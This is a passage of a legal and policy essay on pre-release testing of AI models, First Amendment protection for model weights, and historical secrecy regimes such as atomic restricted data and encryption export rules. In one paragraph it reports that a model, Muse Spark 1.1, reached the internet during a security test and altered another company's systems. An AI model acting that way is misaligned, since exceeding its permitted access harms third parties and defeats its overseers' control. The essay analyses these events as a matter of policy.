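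These protections would make it hard for an official to block a model simply because the president disliked the company. But the framework also suggests that government agencies could license evaluators, rate them and assign them to developers, partly to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. An agency with those powers could assign a harsh evaluator to a company it disliked, or declare that company's evaluator unqualified. Random assignment and published criteria would reduce this risk but not eliminate it. The protections are also optional, so a legislature could leave them out.

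The other suspicion is that Anthropic wants rules that hurt its competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this accusation on the day Amodei's essay appeared. The accusation intensified in July after Anthropic declined to sign Nvidia's letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described that decision as leaving the company alone in defending a business model that Google and OpenAI also depend on. Amodei replied in his statement for Anthropic that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese models because a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He would also exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

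This is a good answer to the charge that he wants a ban, but it doesn't fully deal with the testing rule's effect on open-weight models. Because the assessment takes active safeguards into account, a hosted model could pass with the help of filters and monitoring, while an equally capable open-weight model failed. The difference in risk is real and may justify the difference in treatment, but the rule would still favour companies that sell hosted models. The exemption for smaller developers, by contrast, is too lenient, because a company that built a dangerous model cheaply would escape the rules. Anthropic concedes that the law may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do.

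MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues more directly in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* for treating open and closed models equally. He was responding to reports that the US government's voluntary safety reviews excluded open-weight models. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from testing. He wants to ban any model that fails, open or closed, and to make compliance a condition of access to the American market.

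Opponents say that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove them from hosted models, for instance by retraining. This is his weakest argument, because a host can still cut off those customers. A better answer is to test the model without its safeguards, as Salvador's scheme would. MacCarthy says less about favouritism. He calls the existing programme "voluntary in name only" and acknowledges that some people don't trust the administration to run it. He proposes that Congress create a permanent programme with "adequate standards of public accountability", but he doesn't define those standards.

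### One ambiguous result under both systems

Suppose an outside laboratory tests whether the AI model Heron helps beginners plan how to grow a dangerous virus. Twenty people use Heron with its safeguards removed, and 20 others use a search engine. Nine people in the Heron group (45 percent) produce a workable plan, compared with six in the search engine group (30 percent). With such small groups, the difference could easily be due to chance. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 percentage points worse with Heron to about 45 points better, so the test has not shown whether Heron is dangerous or safe.

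Under approval regulation, the agency might have required Larkfield to show with 95 percent confidence that Heron raises the success rate by less than ten percentage points. This result doesn't show that, so Larkfield could not publish Heron. Nobody would have to show that Heron would help a terrorist. Larkfield could run a bigger trial, but even if both groups then succeeded 30 percent of the time, it would need about 160 people in each to bring the upper end of the range down to ten points. It could also apply for a hosted launch with monitoring.

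Under Anthropic's framework, Larkfield may publish, assuming that it is large enough for the rules to apply and has filed its documents, because a qualified evaluator did not find a significant risk and the agency cannot act on its own suspicion. The agency may be able to act only if the evaluator complains that it had too little time or access for a proper trial, which counts as a violation. Much therefore depends on who decides what a proper trial is. If the standards for evaluators required hundreds of participants, Larkfield would have to produce much stronger evidence, and the framework would begin to resemble an approval system.

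The other proposals differ in the same way. Özcan and colleagues would allow a model's weights to be published only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated, so Larkfield would have to keep Heron's weights closed for now, though it might offer some narrower access. They call their proposal a middle way between open and closed, but it puts the burden of proof for publishing weights on the developer, as approval regulation does. MacCarthy would ban models that fail their assessments, but doesn't say whether an inconclusive result counts as a failure.

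With results like this, approval regulation will sometimes keep a harmless model from hospitals that could have used it, and conditional restriction will sometimes allow the release of a dangerous one. The government can limit the second kind of mistake if the model is hosted. If a later trial of 400 people shows that Heron does help beginners, a court can order Larkfield to restrict access, but the order will come too late if Larkfield has already published the weights.

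Amodei calls for testing before release, but Anthropic's framework only requires developers to engage an evaluator "regularly" and doesn't make each launch wait for the evaluator's review. A legislature could fix this by requiring the review before a developer publishes a model's weights.

That would still not settle what to do when test results are inconclusive. The argument that publication is irreversible supports demanding more proof from a developer that wants to publish a model's weights than from one that wants to host the model. Amodei doesn't go that far; he would test open and closed models alike and use the results to judge whether openness adds risk. Heron's results don't show whether it does, so whether its weights go online would depend on the rule about who has to prove what.

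## Whether publishing model weights is protected speech

If a US agency refused to let Larkfield publish Heron's weights, the company could argue that the refusal violated the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". A judge would first have to decide whether the First Amendment applies to weights, a question lawyers call *coverage*. If it doesn't, the government could ban publication about as easily as it bans the sale of a dangerous chemical. If it does, the government might still win, but it would have to justify the refusal, and American courts have been very skeptical of official attempts to stop a publication in advance.

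No court appears to have decided whether weights are speech, so both sides argue from cases about newspapers, films and computer code.

### Newspapers, secrets and films

In the 1920s a Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A county attorney used it against Jay Near's *Saturday Press*, which had accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), by five votes to four. The majority held that the chief purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication, and that officials whom Near had libelled could sue him afterwards. It allowed for exceptions, such as a wartime ban on publishing the sailing dates of troopships.

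The government tried to use the national-security exception in 1971, when it asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court put a heavy burden on the government but didn't say what would satisfy it. Lawyers usually quote Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion, which only one other justice joined. He would have stopped publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher wrongly attribute this standard to the unsigned opinion. The government has rarely met Stewart's standard, although a federal judge did block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979.

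Courts treat licensing systems somewhat differently. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing a film without submitting it, even though the state agreed that the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction but didn't outlaw film licensing. It required a censor who wanted to ban a film to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. Any ban before the court's decision had to be brief, and the court had to decide promptly. Under other cases, a licensing law must also give officials clear standards, so that they can't refuse whatever they dislike.

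In 2002 the Court relaxed these requirements for permits that don't depend on the content of speech. It upheld Chicago's permit system for large events in city parks without requiring the full *Freedman* procedure, though it still expected clear standards and access to the courts.

Judges also examine rules that are not prior restraints more strictly when they regulate the content of speech than when they regulate its other features. Mark and Scher give the example of public service announcements. A state that bans pictures of cannabis in them is regulating content, so it must pass *strict scrutiny* by showing that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A state that bans all televised announcements after 10 p.m. faces only *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a rule that doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.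 Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny but often win under intermediate scrutiny.

### Encryption and DVDs

Programmers write *source code*, which people can read. Software translates it into *object code*, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The first major free-speech cases about code depended partly on this difference.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get permission to share it, and the State Department refused permission for both the source code and his paper explaining it. In 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, and found that the licensing rules were a prior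 restraint without adequate safeguards. The dissenting judge considered the code a tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages. The majority did not rule on object code, because the record contained no evidence that people used it to express anything.

*Bernstein* is the usual source for the slogan "code is speech", but the opinion has no legal force. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case with more judges, but the rehearing never happened. Rozenshtein writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the government settled with Bernstein and let him post his work.

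*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still binding in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use scores that most people can't read. The code's function was relevant only at the next stage, when the government had to justify its export rule under intermediate scrutiny. The judges sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the rule was valid, although the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, told NTIA that the court had ruled against the government.

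In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, who had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never speech and that a program's communication with an ordinary user sometimes is. It also held that code one programmer shares with another, including object code, is speech if it conveys information a person can understand. But the court found that the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, so it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order forbidding Corley to post the program. The decision is still binding in those three states.

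Under *Junger* and *Corley*, it is fairly easy to argue that code is speech, but much harder to win a case with that argument. Mark and Scher list several later decisions in which judges upheld restrictions on software because the government was regulating what the software did. In one, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but the judge let the prosecution go ahead.

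### Files for printing guns

The latest appeals-court ruling on code concerns 3D-printed guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making firearms, including a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. Its earlier dispute with the federal government ended in a settlement, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts. But in July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing the files for state residents. That November, New Jersey made it a crime to send digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone in the state who was not a licensed or registered manufacturer.

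The company sued, and on February 12, 2026 it lost in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. Writing for a unanimous panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not code that is purely functional. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison with musical scores because playing music is always expressive, whereas a program can carry out a task without expressing anything. She borrowed a counterexample from the law professor Orin Kerr, who noted that robbery isn't speech even though robbing a bank may be the best way to teach someone how to rob one. She found navigation charts a closer comparison, because they convey information but courts have treated them as products, like a compass.

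Under her ruling, a court has to consider five things before deciding whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code:

- its technical nature, for example whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- its purpose
- what it communicates, if anything

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't supply these facts. The complaint listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but it didn't explain what each file did or which ones the law restricted. The trial judge had invited the company to add details, and it declined. The Third Circuit therefore didn't decide whether gun files are speech, whether the law was a prior restraint, or whether New Jersey could justify it. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) presented the ruling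 as improving technology companies' chances of protecting their code as speech, if judges find the code expressive enough.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April. In August, Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case and to follow *Junger*, under which a court considers what code does only after accepting that it is speech. The company argues that the Third Circuit's approach makes people explain an unfamiliar technology in expert detail before any judge will examine the government's reasons. The complaint is reasonable, although the company passed up its own chance to provide that explanation. A federal judge in Florida had adopted the five-part test two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling.

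In September the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond by October 26. A single justice can request a response, so the order didn't mean that the Court would hear the case (Edwards 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

None of the code rulings that Krause or Defense Distributed discuss concerned the weights of an AI model.

### Whether weights express anything to people

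In March 2024 civil-society groups and academics, led by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla, submitted a joint comment to the US Commerce Department. They relied on the source-code cases to warn that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "implicate the First Amendment" and unconstitutionally obstruct scientific discussion.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, replied that those cases don't extend to weights. He printed the source code for a toy model next to its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but the weights are a block of numbers, and a real model has billions of them. Even an expert has to run a model or analyse it with other software to learn much about it. People share weights mainly so that computers can run the model. Rozenshtein also answered the argument that weights are a kind of scientific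 data, like the output of a seismograph, by saying that people mostly use them to make a computer do something and only rarely as a description of the world.

Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion about weights, but they think the First Amendment probably does protect the *algorithms* used to train and run a model. Engineers write these as readable text, discuss them and learn similar ones in graduate courses. On this view, the government could much more easily stop Larkfield from posting Heron's weights than from explaining how it trained Heron.

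Their argument compares weights with object code and relies partly on the mistaken claim that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*. The majority left that question open. In *Corley*, the court went further and treated object code as speech between programmers, but it assumed that a programmer could understand the code. Nobody can read Heron's weights in that way. Correcting the mistake therefore makes the comparison less decisive but does little to help Larkfield.

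The Center for Democracy & Technology makes a better argument for First Amendment coverage in its comment to NTIA. It admits that people can't read weights directly, and that this may matter to a court. But weights reflect patterns in an enormous amount of human writing, and a person who runs them with the right software can get essays, stories and explanations. The Supreme Court has recognized a right to receive information as well as express it. The Center concludes that weights may be even more expressive than encryption code.

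The fact that people can't read model weights shouldn't settle the matter by itself. Nobody can read the numbers in a digital music file either, but a ban on sharing songs in that form would clearly restrict speech. A more important difference is that the music file contains a particular song that somebody chose to record. Heron's weights are more like a printing press in that they contain no particular message from Larkfield, since their output depends on what each user asks.

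Even so, the First Amendment limits what governments can do to printing presses. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A ban on weights might likewise violate the rights of people who want to write with them, even if the weights themselves express nothing. Rozenshtein accepts a version of this argument. He writes that the government couldn't ban a video game just because nobody can read its object code, and that a restriction on weights might be unconstitutional if it kept people from using models. He thinks this will seldom matter, because most people use hosted models and don't need the weights.

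That reply works for someone who can get help with a letter from Claude or ChatGPT, but less well for a novelist whose subject every hosted service refuses to discuss. If the government banned open weights, a few companies would decide what people could write with AI, a concentration of control over expression that the Center for Democracy & Technology warns about. A court would have to decide how much it matters that the companies set those limits but the government removed the alternative.

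Researchers might have a stronger claim than Larkfield. Suppose a university laboratory sends weights to another laboratory so that the recipients can check a published result. Under the Third Circuit's test, who sent the weights, who received them and why would all support the claim that the laboratories were communicating. The government could reply with another of Kerr's examples, which Rozenshtein quotes. Taking a padlock apart may be the best way to learn how it works, but selling padlocks isn't speech. The laboratory would need to show that its researchers use weights to exchange ideas, rather than simply learning about an object by examining it.

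Someone might also publish weights as a protest, for instance against AI regulation. Rozenshtein thinks the First Amendment would then apply, but that the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the protest and restricted no more speech than necessary.

Under existing law, courts seem more likely to accept Rozenshtein's conclusion that there is no *general* right to distribute weights than the broad claim that weights are speech. But that conclusion leaves much uncertain about users and researchers. Mark and Scher, who want dangerous models restricted, advise lawmakers to write their rules on the assumption that courts will protect AI strongly.

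### Whether a rule targets content or function

If a court decided that the First Amendment covers Heron's weights, the level of scrutiny would depend largely on why the government wants to restrict them.

If officials fear that Heron will break into computers by itself, the case resembles *Corley*. The danger comes from what the software does, and it would be the same if nobody read Heron's output. A court could call the rule content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny.

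Biological weapons are a harder case because, if Heron explains how to grow a dangerous virus, the harm depends on a person reading the explanation and acting on it. Mark and Scher accept that such instructions are speech, and that a court might therefore treat a safety test about them as a restriction on content. They distinguish such a test from the censorship in DeepSeek R1, which refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, because the test aims to prevent dangerous conduct rather than suppress political criticism. The government's motive is better, but a rule about virus-growing instructions still singles out a subject. Courts could therefore apply strict scrutiny to the rule, even though this kind of harm is the strongest reason to act before publication.

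A rule could avoid mentioning any subject by restricting all models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. But the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that the number of operations used in training doesn't clearly correspond to any specific risk. Such a rule would restrict harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. A crude rule is therefore harder to defend as a fit for the problem, but the more precisely a rule identifies dangerous knowledge, the more it looks like regulation of content.

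Under strict scrutiny, the government could easily show that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, but it would have more difficulty showing that the danger is real enough and the rule narrow enough. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts. The government didn't have to prove that either group involved was planning an imminent attack, which helps a government worried about future misuse of AI. But the Court stressed that the ban applied only to people working with such groups and left everyone free to speak independently. Larkfield would be offering Heron to everyone, with no connection to any terrorist, so the case gives much weaker support to a ban on publication.

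Intermediate scrutiny would be easier to pass. Mark and Scher note that courts have accepted road safety and energy conservation as important interests, and preventing an AI-assisted attack on a power grid is at least as important. But the judges in *Junger* wanted the government to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them directly. In March 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the evidence didn't show a material added risk from open models in areas such as biological weapons. The government could now use Claude Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face to make a better case about cyberattacks. Both involved closed models, though, so it would still have to connect that evidence to open weights.

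A model's many uses also make a ban harder to defend. Nobel and colleagues point out that governments earlier considered prohibiting narrow categories of open-source software, such as strong encryption and DVD-decryption tools. The program in *Corley* had one main function, whereas Heron can translate, write software and help with diagnoses. A ban aimed at one dangerous ability would take away all the others. A judge might ask why the government couldn't instead require Larkfield to remove the dangerous ability before publishing the model. The answer would depend on whether anyone knew how to remove it reliably.

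### A ban, a licence and a duty to test

Congress could make it a crime to publish certain weights, as New Jersey did with gun files. Such a law would punish publication after the fact, so it technically wouldn't be a prior restraint, although it might deter Larkfield just as effectively. An order forbidding Larkfield to post Heron would be a prior restraint if weights are speech.

If the court applied Stewart's standard from the Pentagon Papers case, the inconclusive results of Heron's virus trial would almost certainly not justify the order. Mark and Scher themselves find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. But if the court followed *Corley* and decided that the order targeted Heron's function, the order would have to pass only intermediate scrutiny. If the court held that weights aren't speech, the First Amendment would probably not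 block the order, although the agency would still need authority from Congress.

The Center for Democracy & Technology ranks requiring a licence to publish model weights as the most constitutionally doubtful of the options it considers. It expects courts to reject any licensing system that lacks clear criteria, time limits and quick access to a judge. Mark and Scher are more optimistic. They argue that a licence requirement isn't an outright ban, and that testing a model for behaviour such as seeking power or deceiving its users is very different from censorship.

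The outcome could depend on who bears the burden of proof. If *Freedman* applied in full, the government would have to go to court and justify stopping publication. Salvador's approval scheme, which puts the burden on the developer, would need substantial changes to comply, and Anthropic's framework would need fewer. Supporters of approval therefore have a strong legal reason to present their tests as content-neutral, because content-neutral tests might not have to follow the full procedure.

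A restriction on publishing weights would need clear standards in any case. Defense Distributed also argued that New Jersey's law was too vague, and Krause disagreed because a jury can determine whether a file can program a printer to make a gun. It is much harder to determine whether Heron would give a terrorist significant help. Until testers agree on what counts as significant and how to measure it, officials will have the kind of discretion that licensing cases are meant to prevent.

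**A duty to test and report.** A reporting rule doesn't stop Larkfield from publishing, but it compels the company to speak, which the First Amendment also limits. Courts are more willing to accept a duty to disclose plain facts when it applies to a business selling something. The Center for Democracy & Technology expects a rule limited to commercial developers to be safer from a First Amendment challenge than one that also covers a student who posts weights for free.

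The content of Larkfield's required reports would also matter. A rule about Heron's ability to write malware concerns a function, whereas one about hate speech or election disinformation would involve decisions about what Heron may write, which a court might compare with an editor's decisions about what to print. Even a duty to assess risks may fail a constitutional challenge. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that a law was probably unconstitutional because it required websites to assess and plan for risks to children.

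A reporting duty could become something closer to a licence, depending on when the reports are due. If Larkfield sends its results to the government when it publishes Heron or afterwards, nobody has restrained the publication. If it must send them beforehand, officials could use the delay to put pressure on the company. But only early reports would let the government act before the weights are out. The Center thinks a court could rule either way on a duty to report before publication. If the law barred Larkfield from publishing whenever Heron failed a test, the duty to test would in effect be a licensing requirement.

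Rules on use raise the fewest constitutional problems. The government can require audits of an AI system that screens job applicants or tenants, and it can prosecute people who commit crimes with a model. American legislators therefore have a legal reason to prefer rules on use, even where restricting publication might work better.

A ban on a hosted launch would raise a different question, because Larkfield wouldn't be giving anyone the weights. Mark and Scher would treat a licence for hosted access like a licence for publication, and they expect courts to protect text that people create with a model. In its petition, Defense Distributed quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's remark in a 2024 case that an algorithm may simply carry out people's expressive choices. But in the same opinion Barrett doubted whether this would hold if a large language model made the choices itself. The June 2026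 order to Anthropic concerned hosted models, so a court could rule on that order without settling whether publishing weights is speech.

### Prior restraint in European human-rights law

European human-rights law gives governments more room to restrict publication in advance. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but allows restrictions that have a basis in law and are necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as national security or preventing crime. The European Court of Human Rights doesn't presume that prior restraints are unlawful, but it examines them with particular care.

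Its best-known judgment on the subject, *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer. The British government had obtained court orders barring newspapers from printing the author's allegations. The European court accepted the orders for the period before the book came out in the United States in July 1987. It found that keeping them in force afterwards violated Article 10, because the information was no longer secret.

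The court has also applied Article 10 to the means of transmitting and receiving information, including satellite dishes. A European case about weights might therefore depend more on whether the restriction was proportionate to the danger than on whether weights are speech. *Spycatcher* suggests that a government would struggle to justify a ban on weights that people could already download from another country. The government might reply that, unlike a secret that is already public, a dangerous model can do more harm each time another person gets a copy.

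## Earlier attempts to control the publication of dangerous knowledge

The British government lost control of *Spycatcher*, a spy's memoirs, once Americans could buy it in shops. Governments and scientists have also tried to hold back much more dangerous knowledge, and some of their controls lasted for decades. People who want AI models restricted usually cite the atomic bomb, while their opponents cite the printing press and encryption. These cases differ in what people feared, who had the power to stop publication, and whether a reader could do damage with the information alone.

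### Licensing the English press

English rulers feared heresy and rebellion, so from 1538 they made printers get official approval for most books. Under the Licensing Act of 1662, the secretaries of state approved books on history and politics, senior judges approved law books, and the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London approved most of the rest. The Stationers' Company, the London printers' guild, searched for illegal presses. The same system protected its members' exclusive rights to popular titles, which gave it a good reason to help.

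Licensing lasted about 150 years, with interruptions. It ended in 1695, when the House of Commons refused to renew the act, mostly on practical grounds. Members complained about the guild's monopoly, arbitrary searches and books stuck at customs. John Locke, who campaigned against renewal, objected that the monopoly made decent editions of Latin authors expensive. After 1695, authors in England no longer needed approval before publishing, but they could still go to prison for seditious libel.

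The guild's role supports Howard's fear that licensing protects established firms. But press licensing is a poor guide to controlling knowledge that can kill people, because the censors were mostly protecting the church and the government from criticism.

### The physicists' silence

In early 1939, soon after German chemists reported that they had split the uranium atom, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in America and France to withhold some of their results because he feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb. The crucial question was whether each split atom released enough neutrons to split others in a chain reaction. Szilard had no authority to stop anyone from publishing, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused his request. In April the team published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per split atom. Within days, German scientists were writing to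 their government about uranium.

The second attempt went better because the war had started and the scientists had a common enemy. Szilard withheld one of his own papers in February 1940. Later that year the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. Authors complied voluntarily until the army took over the research and imposed its own secrecy.

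The best evidence that this silence mattered concerns graphite. A reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. American scientists found by measurement that graphite would work well, and they kept their paper on it secret. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. In a history of classification quoted by Mark and Scher, Arvin Quist of Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggests that the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American paper.

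That may be true, but the missing paper would have corrected only one mistake in a programme that had several other problems. At least one German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities in the graphite could explain the bad result, and the army seems to have preferred heavy water partly because very pure graphite would have been expensive. By 1942 the army had also concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war.

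In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

### Restricted data

After the war, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category of information called *restricted data* that is secret unless the government decides otherwise. It covers the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of the material that fuels them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret", because on the government's reading the law applies from the moment someone has the idea, even if that person has never seen an official document. The government can prosecute people who reveal restricted data and can ask a court to stop them in advance.

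The law is still in force. Mark and Scher propose it as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research rather than restricting finished models. They point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that only nine states have them, and that there are no widely publicised reports of a terrorist group getting one. They claim only that secrecy may have helped indirectly, and the evidence would not support a much stronger claim.

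The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs. Britain followed in 1952. The basic science had been public before the war, as Mark and Scher acknowledge, and days after Hiroshima the US government published a long technical account of the project.

In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory tested how much protection the remaining nuclear secrets gave. It hired a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design an atomic bomb using only public information. They had a credible design in less than three years.

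They had no bomb, however, because they had no plutonium. The wartime project had employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and spent most of its money producing plutonium and enriched uranium. Anyone who wants a bomb still needs one of these materials, and governments guard and count them. Secrecy and the scarcity of these materials have operated together since 1945, so nobody can measure how much secrecy achieved alone, but the Livermore experiment suggests that scarcity did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

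### The hydrogen bomb article

The strongest test of the "born secret" rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out roughly how a hydrogen bomb uses the radiation from a small atomic bomb to compress its fuel. He relied on published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. The government feared that the article would help other countries build hydrogen bombs and asked a federal judge, Robert Warren, to block its publication.

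In March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren barred a magazine from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop the bomb faster. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. This is very close to the argument for restricting AI models under uncertainty, and it has the same weakness. A judge who gives enough weight to the worst outcome can justify stopping almost anything that might contribute to it.

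The order lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher for the magazine's side found a report with sensitive details about hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified the report by mistake. Charles Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then put similar information in a letter to a senator. A Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter on September 16, and the government dropped the case the next day. The magazine published Morland's article that autumn.

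The appeals court never ruled, so Warren's order is a weak precedent for either side. Nobody has shown that any country built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. A reader would have needed a working atomic bomb to set off a hydrogen bomb, and an atomic bomb required plutonium or enriched uranium.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

Patent secrecy is a less famous control that has applied to far more people. The US Patent Office screens applications for inventions that might matter to national security and shows them to defence agencies. The office explained in the Federal Register (2026) that the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order if the head of an agency decides that publication would harm national security. The office then neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. An inventor who reveals the invention anyway can go to prison for up to two years.

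This power began with a 1917 law that allowed the commissioner to keep an invention secret "until the end of the war", according to an encyclopedia article on the *Invention Secrecy Act*. Congress made the system permanent in 1951. An order now lasts for up to a year, but an agency can renew it as often as it likes.

According to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force at the end of September 2024. Agencies had imposed 356 new orders in the previous twelve months, compared with 45 in fiscal year 2020, and had rescinded 40, less than one percent of the total. *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal year 2025.

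The system is usually less harsh than these numbers make it sound. About 40 percent of the new orders in 2024 were of a type meant for export-controlled technology, which generally lets the inventor share the work with other Americans. Many of the inventors work for the government or its contractors and expect secrecy. The harder cases are "John Doe" orders, which agencies impose on private inventors. Agencies issued 25 of these in fiscal year 2023 and none in 2024. In 2018 they made up 43 of the 85 new orders, and the Federation of American Scientists called them constitutionally suspect because they restrain private speech in advance. As of 2007, nobody had successfully challenged one in court, according to an earlier report by the federation.

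It is almost impossible for outsiders to tell whether the orders protect anyone, because the inventions are secret and outsiders can't check whether an enemy would have wanted them or had already invented the same thing. An order doesn't stop a foreign engineer from having the same idea. When the Federation asked whether inventors had patented any of the inventions released in 2018, the Patent Office had no record of such patents. The inventions may have lost their value while they were secret, or never had much. The system has survived for over 70 years partly because inventors bring their work to the government themselves, in the hope of a patent.

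### Pressure on cryptographers

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on codes. In 1976 and 1977, researchers at Stanford and MIT published methods of *public-key cryptography*, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break.

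The first pressure came in July 1977, when Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the professional society for electrical engineers that researchers who discussed cryptography at an international conference might be breaking arms-export law. MIT's researchers had promised to mail their paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, but they stopped sending it for several months while lawyers looked into the issue. At Stanford, Martin Hellman gave his students' conference talks himself, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

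The government then imposed two secrecy orders in 1978, one on George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and one on a group of inventors in Seattle who had built a voice scrambler. Davida and the Seattle group both went to the press, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

The NSA then tried cooperation. A panel of academics and officials recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing them. Authors could ignore the agency's advice, but Davida, who was on the panel, still dissented. Voluntary review caused few open conflicts, which could mean that it worked or that it stopped little of importance. In 1989 the agency persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper on ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at the company. John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it on the internet.

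Total secrecy had not kept public-key cryptography from spreading either. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, had discovered its main ideas between 1970 and 1974, but the agency said nothing in public until 1997. The American researchers found the same methods within a few years, without access to the secret work. Because we also know both dates, this is unusually good evidence about independent discovery. A few years is a useful lead for a spy agency, but it would not have been enough to keep the methods out of public use.

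### Limits on encryption exports

The export rules on software had more effect. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. From 1992, they could get quick approval for products with short keys, typically 40 bits long.

The export rules divided software into a strong version for American customers, with 128-bit keys, and a weaker version for export, with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about a trillion, and can be found by trying them all. Each extra bit doubles the work. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The same machines would have needed roughly 10²³ years to break a 128-bit key.

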